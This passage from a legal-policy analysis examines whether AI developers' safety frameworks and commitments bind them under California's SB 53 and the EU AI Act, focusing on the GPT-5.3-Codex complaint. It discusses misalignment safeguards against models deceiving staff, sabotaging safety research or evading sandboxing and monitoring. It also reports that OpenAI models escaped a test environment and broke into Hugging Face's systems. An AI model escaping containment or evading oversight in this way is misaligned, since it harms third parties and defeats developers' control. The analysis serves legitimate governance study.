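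OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement for evaluators. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI systems may be used to improve their successors. He recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for that purpose. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time, but no law would stop it from shortening the wait.

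## California's SB 53 and the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Anthropic's 14-day wait is voluntary, but since 1 January 2026 California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they write. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework appeared to require.

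### What the law requires

SB 53 applies to developers of very large models, and most of the duties relevant here fall on "large" frontier developers. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It is "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

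The main duty is in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with," and publish a frontier AI framework, the statute's name for a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including how it decides whether a model is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The section sets no minimum for any of these, so a developer must explain its approach to outside testing, for example, but can choose how much testing to promise.

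The framework also need only cover catastrophic risks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes these as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A cyber filter could fall within the framework because it might stop a very damaging attack, but a filter against petty fraud probably would not.

Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It needs nobody's consent for the change. Unlike California's rule for deleting an environmental mitigation measure, the statute sets no standard for the justification.

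The 30-day publication window also leaves a gap. A developer could change its framework and loosen its filter on the same day, and the public might learn of both a month later. The developer would be in breach during that month if it must comply with the published version, but not if it must comply with the version it has adopted internally. The section does not settle which version applies, so a cautious developer would publish the new framework before loosening the filter.

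When a developer releases a new model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report. Much of the report is basic information, such as the release date, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps they took to fulfill the framework. They can put all this in a system card.

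Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They may redact published documents for reasons such as protecting trade secrets and public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published version.

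A separate rule prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the rule also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Nolan reports that the total could run into the millions, depending on how serious a breach is and how long it lasts. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Although the tenants of Lincoln Place could go to court over their conditions, SB 53 does not let someone harmed by a developer's breach of its framework do the same. Employees who report serious risks can sue if the company retaliates against them. This protects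 a useful source of information but does not let employees enforce the framework.

These limits fit the law's stated purpose. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that the act is meant to increase transparency, and that safety will also depend on developers taking due care. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies. Companies design their own risk management because they have much of the expertise, and public bodies check the companies' claims about it.

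### Does a system card bind the developer?

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its framework. There is no matching duty to keep doing what a transparency report or system card describes. The consequences of dropping a safeguard therefore depend on where the developer promised it:

| Where the safeguard appears | Duty under SB 53 | If the developer drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Published frontier AI framework | Comply with the framework | A breach, unless the developer changes the framework |
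| System card only | Publish the required information and do not mislead | Probably no breach, unless the card becomes misleading or a framework requirement goes unmet |
| Separate voluntary policy | Do not mislead about catastrophic risk | Probably no breach if the developer is open about the change |

If a developer names a safeguard only in a system card, then, that statement most likely has to be true when the developer makes it. The good-faith exception supports this reading, because a court would have to consider what was reasonable in the circumstances at the time.

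A system card stays online, and customers keep reading it. If a developer describes its filter in January, switches it off in March and leaves the card unchanged, the Attorney General could argue that the developer is still making the January statement. SB 53 has no rule on this. Even if the argument succeeded, the developer could comply by adding a dated note to the card telling customers that the filter was off, without restoring it.

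A system card can become more binding indirectly, through the developer's framework. Suppose the framework requires protection against cyber misuse, and the card identifies a filter as that protection. A developer that switches the filter off without replacing it has broken its framework. It may still replace the filter with another safeguard it considers good enough.

Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it listed safety training, automated monitoring, "trusted access" for the model's more advanced capabilities, and enforcement informed by threat intelligence as safeguards. OpenAI's framework mentions a trusted access program only as one possible safeguard. The company could therefore end trusted access without breaching its framework, as long as the remaining protections met the framework's own standard.

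Loosening a safeguard might also require a new transparency report, if the change amounted to a substantial modification of the model. But each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require one.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that the company relaxed after release. OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex, its coding agent, without internet access, which reduced risks such as prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in outside material hijack the model. Users said they understood the risks and wanted more flexibility, partly because an agent often needs to download missing software components. OpenAI then let them turn on internet access for each project. It described the change openly and had a sensible reason for it. Under SB 53, a developer could relax such a safeguard without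 publishing any justification, unless its framework required the restriction or the change counted as a substantial modification.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of the company's indicator tests. These involved hacking puzzles, weaknesses in web applications and attacks on a simulated network.

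On two of these tests, GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had not rated High. The two models scored the same on the hacking puzzles, and on the web applications GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. A fairly small improvement can therefore trigger new duties.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had not put in place all the safeguards that the High rating required. The complaint was about misalignment, the possibility that a model acts against its developer's intentions by deceiving staff, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Most of the safeguards OpenAI had announced were meant to stop people from misusing the model.

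The dispute turns on one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For each level of capability, the table describes the capability, the "associated risk of severe harm" and the "risk-specific safeguard guidelines". For High cybersecurity, the guidelines require three kinds of protection:

- security controls that meet the High standard;
- safeguards against misuse that meet the High standard, for external deployment;
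- safeguards against misalignment that meet the High standard, "for large-scale internal deployment".

The Midas Project argues that the High rating was enough to require the misalignment safeguards. The guidelines contain no exception for models with limited autonomy.

OpenAI relied on its framework's description of two risks. The first is that people could carry out more cyberattacks. The second, which begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability," is that models could get past OpenAI's own sandboxing or monitoring. OpenAI argued that the misalignment safeguards were necessary only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The company conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant.

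OpenAI's reading has some support. The guidelines are "risk-specific", and a model without long-range autonomy does not pose the risk that the misalignment safeguards seem designed to address. Another table in the framework covers long-range autonomy as a subject for research. Its "potential response" to a model with that capability is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also rated High or Critical in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement. This shows that OpenAI had the combination of long-range autonomy and a High or Critical rating in mind when it wrote the framework.

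The critics' reading is still the more natural one. One deployment safeguard is conditional on external deployment and the other on large-scale internal deployment. If OpenAI had wanted autonomy to be a further condition, it could have added it there. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's commentary on the 2025 version, had already described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards of this kind.

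Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI should have followed its plan or updated it before the release. Encode was one of three organizations behind SB 53, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, so it had an interest in seeing the law applied broadly.

The requirement's phrase "large-scale internal deployment" could matter as much as the argument about autonomy. The Midas Project complained that the safeguards were missing before deployment, but the requirement concerns use by OpenAI's own staff rather than the public release. To prove a breach, the Attorney General would need evidence of how widely employees were using the model and what protections were in place at the time, and OpenAI holds almost all of it.

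Even if OpenAI's interpretation is correct, it was right to omit the safeguards only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for a serious threat such as a cyberattack. OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated this ability in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, since the company's previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

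The system card further supports the critics. OpenAI credited the model with "proficiency in autonomous operations" and said it could not rule out that the model could automate attacks from start to finish, which is close to the framework's definition of long-range autonomy. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders and were tidier than real ones, so success there might not carry over to protected ones. A model can also be rated High for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, which may take much less autonomy than a complete attack.

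OpenAI was more cautious about cyber capability than about autonomy. It applied the cyber safeguards because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous, but it left out the misalignment safeguards because the model had not shown long-range autonomy. If it had treated uncertainty about autonomy the same way, it might have needed the misalignment safeguards even under its own reading of its framework. SB 53 sets no burden of proof for either judgment, so a developer can choose whichever burden suits it unless its framework specifies one.

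If the clarification in the system card only explained what OpenAI's framework had always meant, OpenAI had nothing more to do. If it narrowed the requirement, it may have been a material change, and OpenAI would then have had to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days. A comment in a system card might not be enough. California judges refused to let San Diego County reinterpret its climate commitment against its plain terms, but it is uncertain whether they would be as strict with a company's own policy. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would count against OpenAI here, but they also tend to read laws that impose penalties narrowly, which could help it.

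SB 53's good-faith exception applies only to the rule against false statements. If OpenAI honestly misunderstood its framework, the exception might excuse it for saying that it complied, but would not excuse a failure to comply.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No official finding on the complaint appears to be public. The Attorney General sued OpenAI that November over a later incident. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that he relied on public nuisance and unfair competition law.

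A court would also need to find that the Preparedness Framework was the document SB 53 required OpenAI to follow. In its reported response, OpenAI disputed what the framework meant and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company can "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of its choice and change it as needed, provided it does not violate the plan or lie about it. OpenAI could probably have prevented the dispute by adding a few words about autonomy to the guidelines before the release and publishing its reason for the change.

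### How a developer can limit its exposure

Vague wording is the easiest way for a developer to protect itself from enforcement. OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework (PF) not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. To prove a breach, the Attorney General would have to show that the safeguards were insufficient even though OpenAI's leadership had judged them sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the parts on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment."

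The Codex complaint was possible because one line of the framework was comparatively precise about which rating called for which safeguard. A developer's lawyers might conclude that the next version should be vaguer. The Supreme Court expected federal land managers to react the same way in *Norton*.

California could resist this by insisting on more detail. Ziosi lists how detailed frameworks must be among the decisions the state has to make as it implements the law. A framework too general to really describe how the developer applies safeguards might already fail the statute's requirements, but there is no clear dividing line.

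A developer can also write flexibility into the framework. If OpenAI lowered its requirements as its clause on competitors allows, for example, it would still be following its framework and might not need to publish a modified one. But SB 53 may make the clause's conditions enforceable, so the Attorney General could sue if OpenAI lowered its requirements without meeting those conditions.

If the framework has no such clause, the developer can amend it. If Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had been its legal framework in California, SB 53 would have required the company to publish a justification for each material change, but would not have prevented the changes.

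Anthropic has instead kept its legal duties in a separate "frontier compliance framework", which Calvin considers weaker than its voluntary policy. Anthropic could therefore drop its unconditional pledge to pause from the voluntary policy without changing what California can enforce.

This arrangement has a reasonable justification, since a company may want to set ambitious goals without risking a fine each time it misses one. But customers and journalists may assume that the stronger and better-known document is the legally binding one. The rule against misleading statements helps a little, because Anthropic cannot claim in either document to use a safeguard against catastrophic risk that it does not use. The legislature could reduce the confusion further by requiring every system card to identify the framework that legally applies to the model.

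### What other states and bills add

Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Ziosi credits the law with inspiring similar ones in New York and Illinois.

New York's RAISE Act will give developers a fifth of California's usual time to report critical safety incidents, and its maximum fine for violations after the first is three times California's. But large developers will still write their own frameworks, so a vague promise about a cyber filter would be about as hard to enforce in New York as in California.

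Illinois's SB 315 addresses the lack of outside checking by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. In a case like the Codex dispute, an auditor could check internal records to see how widely staff were using the model and which misalignment safeguards the company had in place. California officials may have to rely on an investigation or a whistleblower for that information.

An annual audit, however, could come months after a release, when the developer might already have replaced the model. An auditor who checks compliance also doesn't assess the framework itself. If a developer promised only "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor could confirm that somebody had judged them appropriate without knowing how many attacks they stopped.

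The value of an audit also depends on who qualifies as an auditor and who pays, a problem that two California bills from 2025 addressed. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organizations to verify the safety of AI models. Its original version also gave developers certified by these organizations some protection in lawsuits over harm. That would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to choose a lenient verifier. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enroll with the state and that the public be able to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill would make a safeguard binding on its own, but both would make findings about whether a developer had kept to its framework more credible.

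### Proposals to change SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had introduced a stricter bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have required third-party audits. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it after the technology industry objected. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener said audit requirements could return under the next governor.

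A serious incident soon fell outside the narrower law. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said this did not meet SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident. According to the National Law Review's summary of the definition, a developer's loss of control over a model counts when it results in death or bodily injury. A break-in that injures nobody does not fit that category, even if it shows that a developer's controls failed. Wiener said that Newsom should have chosen the earlier bill.

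*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made this request in August 2026, having previously opposed the bill. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes two of the company's proposals. Developers would have to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. They would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models cannot get around the developer's internal controls.

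Both of OpenAI's proposals would put specific safeguards into the statute, where a developer could not remove them by editing its framework. They would also bind OpenAI's large competitors. But they cover models in training and testing, so they would do little about a company that released a model with a strong cyber filter and loosened the filter three months later.

In November, the Newsom administration recommended that the state set baseline safety standards. Those standards could cover that case if the legislature applied them to models already on the market. A standard that required a specific test result, such as a filter stopping a set share of attacks, would also be harder to reinterpret than OpenAI's guidelines.

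Federal policy could undo much of this. On 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect, President Trump signed an executive order that discouraged state regulation of AI in favor of a uniform national policy. Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to take no action on AI and tell the states to do the same. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 would lose its force only if Congress overrode it or a court found it invalid. California was still implementing the law in November 2026.

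OpenAI has suggested that the state laws could become the basis of a national standard. A federal law could keep the duty to comply with a published framework and add audits or minimum standards. If it overrode SB 53 without a similar duty, developers' frameworks would again be voluntary under California law, and the state would have to rely on general laws, such as those on unfair competition, when a developer abandoned a safeguard.

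## The European Union's power to make offered commitments binding

Under SB 53, a developer that no longer wants to keep a promise can usually rewrite its framework. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, prevent this. If the developer of a very capable model offers a safeguard during formal talks, the Commission can turn the offer into an obligation that the developer cannot drop on its own. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. But the Act does not make clear whether breaking such an obligation is enough to justify a fine.

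### Duties for models with systemic risk

The Act sets basic duties for every general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many tasks. It sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", whose abilities could cause large-scale harm. It presumes a model belongs to this group if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Article 55 contains the stricter duties. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, developers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. These duties apply whatever a developer has promised, but a duty to "mitigate" does not specify how many attacks a cyber filter must stop.

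The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the duties. These include Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that publishing a model under an open license does not exempt it.

### What the Code of Practice adds

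The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025, describes these general duties in more detail. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. The most important for a cyber filter concern the safety framework, the report on each model, updates to that report, and incidents.

A developer that signs the chapter must write a "state-of-the-art" safety framework with measurable risk tiers and a general description of the safeguards each tier requires. At least once a year it must assess whether it has followed the framework and record any failures and the reasons for them. It must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework or any update.

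The developer can still revise the framework without anyone's consent, but it must explain each change in a changelog and keep the framework at least state of the art. This somewhat limits how far it can lower its standards, but the limit may be weak because the Code defines "best practice" as what the developers of these models accept among themselves.

Before release, the developer must also write a Model Report for the AI Office. This report is much more demanding than the transparency report California requires. The developer must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, describe every safety measure and its limitations, and compare the risks with and without those measures. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results themselves.

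The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If it decided a model was safe to release because a filter stopped most cyberattacks, the loss of that filter would obviously belong on the list. The AI Office could then check the developer's later conduct against that list.

If the developer loosens the filter three months after release, it must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has become materially weaker. If the justification is weaker because the developer deliberately changed the model, it must complete a full new risk assessment and update the report before offering the changed model. In California, by contrast, a developer may publish a change to its framework up to 30 days after making it.

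The better reading of the Code is that a developer has to reassess a model before removing a filter on which its release depended. A developer might object that the filter is separate software, so loosening it is not a change "to a model". The Code gives this some support, because its safety chapter (Samwald et al.) applies to models rather than to the wider systems built around them. But the chapter also requires developers to take surrounding software into account and to describe how the safeguards differ between versions of a model. It adds that signatories should interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk.

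A developer normally has to provide an updated report on its most capable models every six months, even without such a change. The Code also requires outside testing to continue after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is comparable to one already known to be safe. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

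Under the Code, the deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. A breach counts even if it injures nobody, so the Code covers events like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which California did not consider reportable under SB 53.

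### What signing does and does not oblige a developer to do

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed, while Meta was the most prominent company not to sign, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Meta still has to comply with the Act, but must demonstrate its compliance in another way and can expect more requests for information.

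A developer that signs the Code gets a simpler relationship with the regulator. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the Commission will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. A developer can opt out of individual chapters, but it then loses this benefit for the duties those chapters cover.

CSET describes the benefit of following the Code as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that does so is complying with the Act. Under the Code, however, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so regulators could still investigate a signatory that followed every measure if its filter failed badly.

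Breaking the Code is not itself a listed ground for a fine. To fine a signatory that neglected its Model Report, the Commission would have to show that the signatory had also infringed the Act, for example by failing to assess a systemic risk. The neglected report would be good evidence of that. The Commission must also take commitments in the Code into account when it sets a fine.

The Code could also affect developers' legal obligations outside the EU. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53. If a developer adopted such a document as its official framework in California, state law would require it to keep the commitments in it until it changed the document.

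### From a request for information to a recall

Articles 91 to 93 of the Act give the Commission a series of increasingly forceful powers over developers of general-purpose models:

| Step | What the Commission can do | What must come first |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and other information about compliance | A stated legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts | Information that is insufficient, or a need to investigate systemic risk |
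| Structured dialogue (Articles 92 and 93) | Discuss the developer's tests and safeguards | Nothing, and the AI Office may skip this step |
| Request for mitigation (Article 93) | Request specific safeguards | An evaluation that gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Request limits on the model's availability or its removal from the market | A judgment that this is necessary and appropriate |

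The Commission can also request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which set out the basic duties for all general-purpose models. That power does not extend to Article 55, so the Commission normally has to evaluate the model before it can request a better cyber filter.

For this purpose, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission require the same access that a developer's employees have, including to the source code and the model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves). The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. METR has similar access at Anthropic by invitation, but a developer that refuses the Commission can face a fine.

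### How an offer becomes binding

Article 93(3), as published in the European Commission's *Article 93*, sets four conditions for a developer's commitments to become binding. The developer must have a model with systemic risk, and the AI Office must have started a structured dialogue about possible measures. During that dialogue, the developer must offer to implement mitigation measures against a systemic risk in the EU. Finally, the Commission must adopt a decision that makes the commitments binding and declares that there are no further grounds for action.

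A sentence in a system card does not meet these conditions, however firmly worded, and neither does a safety framework routinely sent to the AI Office. The developer would have to offer the same safeguard again during the dialogue. Even then, the Commission has no duty to accept the offer, since under Article 93(3) it "may" make the commitments binding.

Under this provision, the Commission can make binding only what the developer has offered. It can still bargain for more, because a developer that offers too little risks an evaluation, a formal request for stronger safeguards or removal from the European market. An environmental agency has similar leverage over an applicant that needs its permit, but the Commission usually has to use its leverage after the product is on sale.

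Unlike the Council on Environmental Quality's 2011 guidance, Article 93 does not call for a measurable standard, a monitoring schedule or a named person responsible, so the commitments themselves have to include those details. Christoph warns that developers will notice if the first dialogues produce only "vague assurances".

Article 93 also has no amendment procedure. The developer cannot withdraw a commitment by uploading a new document, because the obligation comes from the Commission's decision. The commitment should therefore specify which changes to a filter the developer can make without approval.

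A commitment has to address a systemic risk in the EU, but a developer might offer to run the stricter filter only for European users. An attacker elsewhere could then use the model with the weaker filter against a European hospital. To prevent this, the Commission would have to insist that the commitment cover users outside Europe.

### How such commitments work for online platforms

Christoph compares Article 93(3) to a procedure in EU competition law, in which a company offers to change its conduct and the Commission closes the case without finding an infringement. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has a similar procedure. The Commission first used it for TikTok Lite, a version of the video app that TikTok had launched in France and Spain.

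TikTok Lite users could earn rewards for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April 2024 because it was concerned that the rewards program could be addictive, especially for children, and that TikTok had not properly assessed this risk before launch. The Commission also threatened to suspend the program, and TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later.

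TikTok then offered to withdraw the program from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would circumvent the withdrawal. The Commission made both commitments binding on 5 August 2024, 105 days after opening the case. An AI developer's commitment would need a similar clause against circumvention, to prevent the kind of relabeling that the court rejected at Lincoln Place.

Compliance was easy to monitor because anyone in France or Spain could open the app and look for the rewards. A cyber filter is much harder to check. The commitments that the Commission accepted from the online marketplace AliExpress in June 2025 are a closer comparison, because they included continuing work to detect illegal products, such as medicines that sellers promoted through hidden links. Accepting these commitments did not end the case, and on the same day the Commission issued a preliminary finding that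 AliExpress had breached other duties.

The Digital Services Act allows the Commission to fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching a binding commitment. It also allows daily penalties until the company complies. The Commission can punish a breach without proving the original suspicion, such as that TikTok's rewards were addictive.

### Would a broken AI commitment lead to a fine?

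The AI Act is less clear. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently does any of four things:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
- fails to comply with an information request, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93";
- refuses the access needed for an evaluation.

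The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The official text, current to July 2026, sets the same maximum for all four grounds, although Christoph describes a lower one for failures to provide information or access.

Article 101 does not explicitly list breaking a binding commitment among the grounds for a fine. It mentions these commitments only when it requires the Commission to take them into account in setting the amount of a fine. On a narrow reading, a developer that broke its commitment could face a larger fine for another infringement, but no fine for the breach alone.

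The Commission could argue that a safeguard accepted under Article 93 is, in substance, a measure requested under that article. A decision that "binds" a developer would have little effect if the developer could ignore it without penalty. The procedural regulation also refers to "measures requested pursuant to Article 93(3)", the paragraph on commitments, which suggests that the Commission sees some overlap between commitments and requested measures.

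But the same sentence of the regulation lists binding commitments separately from those measures. The regulation also cannot add a ground for fines that the Act does not contain. A developer could argue that it offered the safeguard rather than receiving a request for it, and that when EU lawmakers want such a penalty, they write it explicitly, as they did in the Digital Services Act. The developer has the better argument on the wording, though a court might give more weight to the provision's purpose.

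Even on the narrow reading, the Commission could respond to a breach. If it had opened fine proceedings and closed them in exchange for the commitments, it could reopen them when the developer stopped complying. It could then fine the developer for failing to mitigate systemic risk as Article 55 requires, using the broken commitment as evidence. Or it could evaluate the model, formally request the same safeguard and impose a fine if the developer refused. Both routes take longer than punishing the breach directly, and the developer might keep the filter loose in the meantime.

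The European Commission can also reopen proceedings if the measures prove ineffective, if the original decision was based on misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly. It could therefore reopen a case over a filter that runs as promised but no longer works, although the regulation does not require anyone to test the filter.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

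The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because his firm represents developers in their dealings with the office.

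Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned model safety and security, outside testing, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks about compliance. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

The Commission did not name the companies. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that the requests were the first use of the new powers. The requests came weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents in which AI models got into outside systems.

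By mid-September the Commission was speaking more sharply. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise, cites a spokesman as saying it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control. He said the Commission could restrict or recall a model in extreme cases. The Commission was also building secure test environments to examine models itself.

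In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. Arab 48 noted that a request for information is not a finding that a company has broken the law. None of these accounts reports a decision under Article 93 making a developer's commitments binding, or a fine under Article 101. The main evidence of the power's value for AI safeguards is therefore its wording and the experience with online platforms.

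### Secrecy, staffing, delay and outsiders

The public sees little of what developers tell the AI Office. Under the Code, developers publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken their safeguards. They can reasonably withhold a list of a filter's gaps, but not the standard the filter must meet or whether it met that standard in the latest test. The tenants of Lincoln Place could enforce the relocation conditions partly because they could read them. Article 93 itself does not require the Commission to publish the commitments it makes binding.

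The AI Office may also lack the staff to check these commitments. Christoph wrote in May 2026 that the unit supervising the most advanced models was small and that few outside experts were qualified to evaluate them. He cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. The Commission can partly offset the shortage by appointing outside experts. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford.

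Concerns about independence may limit how much outside experts can help the Commission. When appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts that person has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This rule protects against conflicts of interest, but it could count against evaluators such as METR, whose staff know Anthropic's systems well because they work inside the company. The Commission may have to choose between experts with recent inside knowledge and experts with no ties to the industry.

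The procedure can also be slow, mainly because an investigation can take months. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The draft regulation had set a minimum of 14 days, which the technology industry group CCIA Europe called "disproportionately tight" in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026).

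The Commission can order interim measures before it opens fine proceedings, and can keep a model off the market. It needs only preliminary evidence of an infringement, but there must be an urgent risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest. A somewhat weaker cyber filter might not pose such a risk. Commitments could be faster in that case if the developer wants to settle, given that the TikTok Lite commitments took 105 days.

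The Commission may still be able to fine the developer if the case is slow. It has five years to impose a fine, and for a continuing breach that period starts only when the breach ends. Each formal step, such as an information request, restarts the period, up to a normal limit of ten years. These rules help the Commission punish the developer but do little to protect people while the filter is weak.

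People outside the Commission and the developer have a limited role. Verdict reports that the Commission has set up confidential tools for complaints and whistleblowers. Companies that build products on another developer's model can also lodge a formal complaint, and if the complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must let them comment before it closes the case. The procedural regulation gives no such right to a hospital that suffers a cyberattack after a developer loosens its filter, unless the hospital also builds on the model.

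## California's safety agreement with OpenAI and its 2026 lawsuit

In Europe, a developer's safeguard can become binding after the developer offers it in formal talks. California's Attorney General also negotiated commitments from OpenAI, in October 2025, but he used his power over charities to obtain them. About a year later, he sued OpenAI under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances because its AI agents had broken into another company's systems during tests.

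### The agreement behind OpenAI's restructuring

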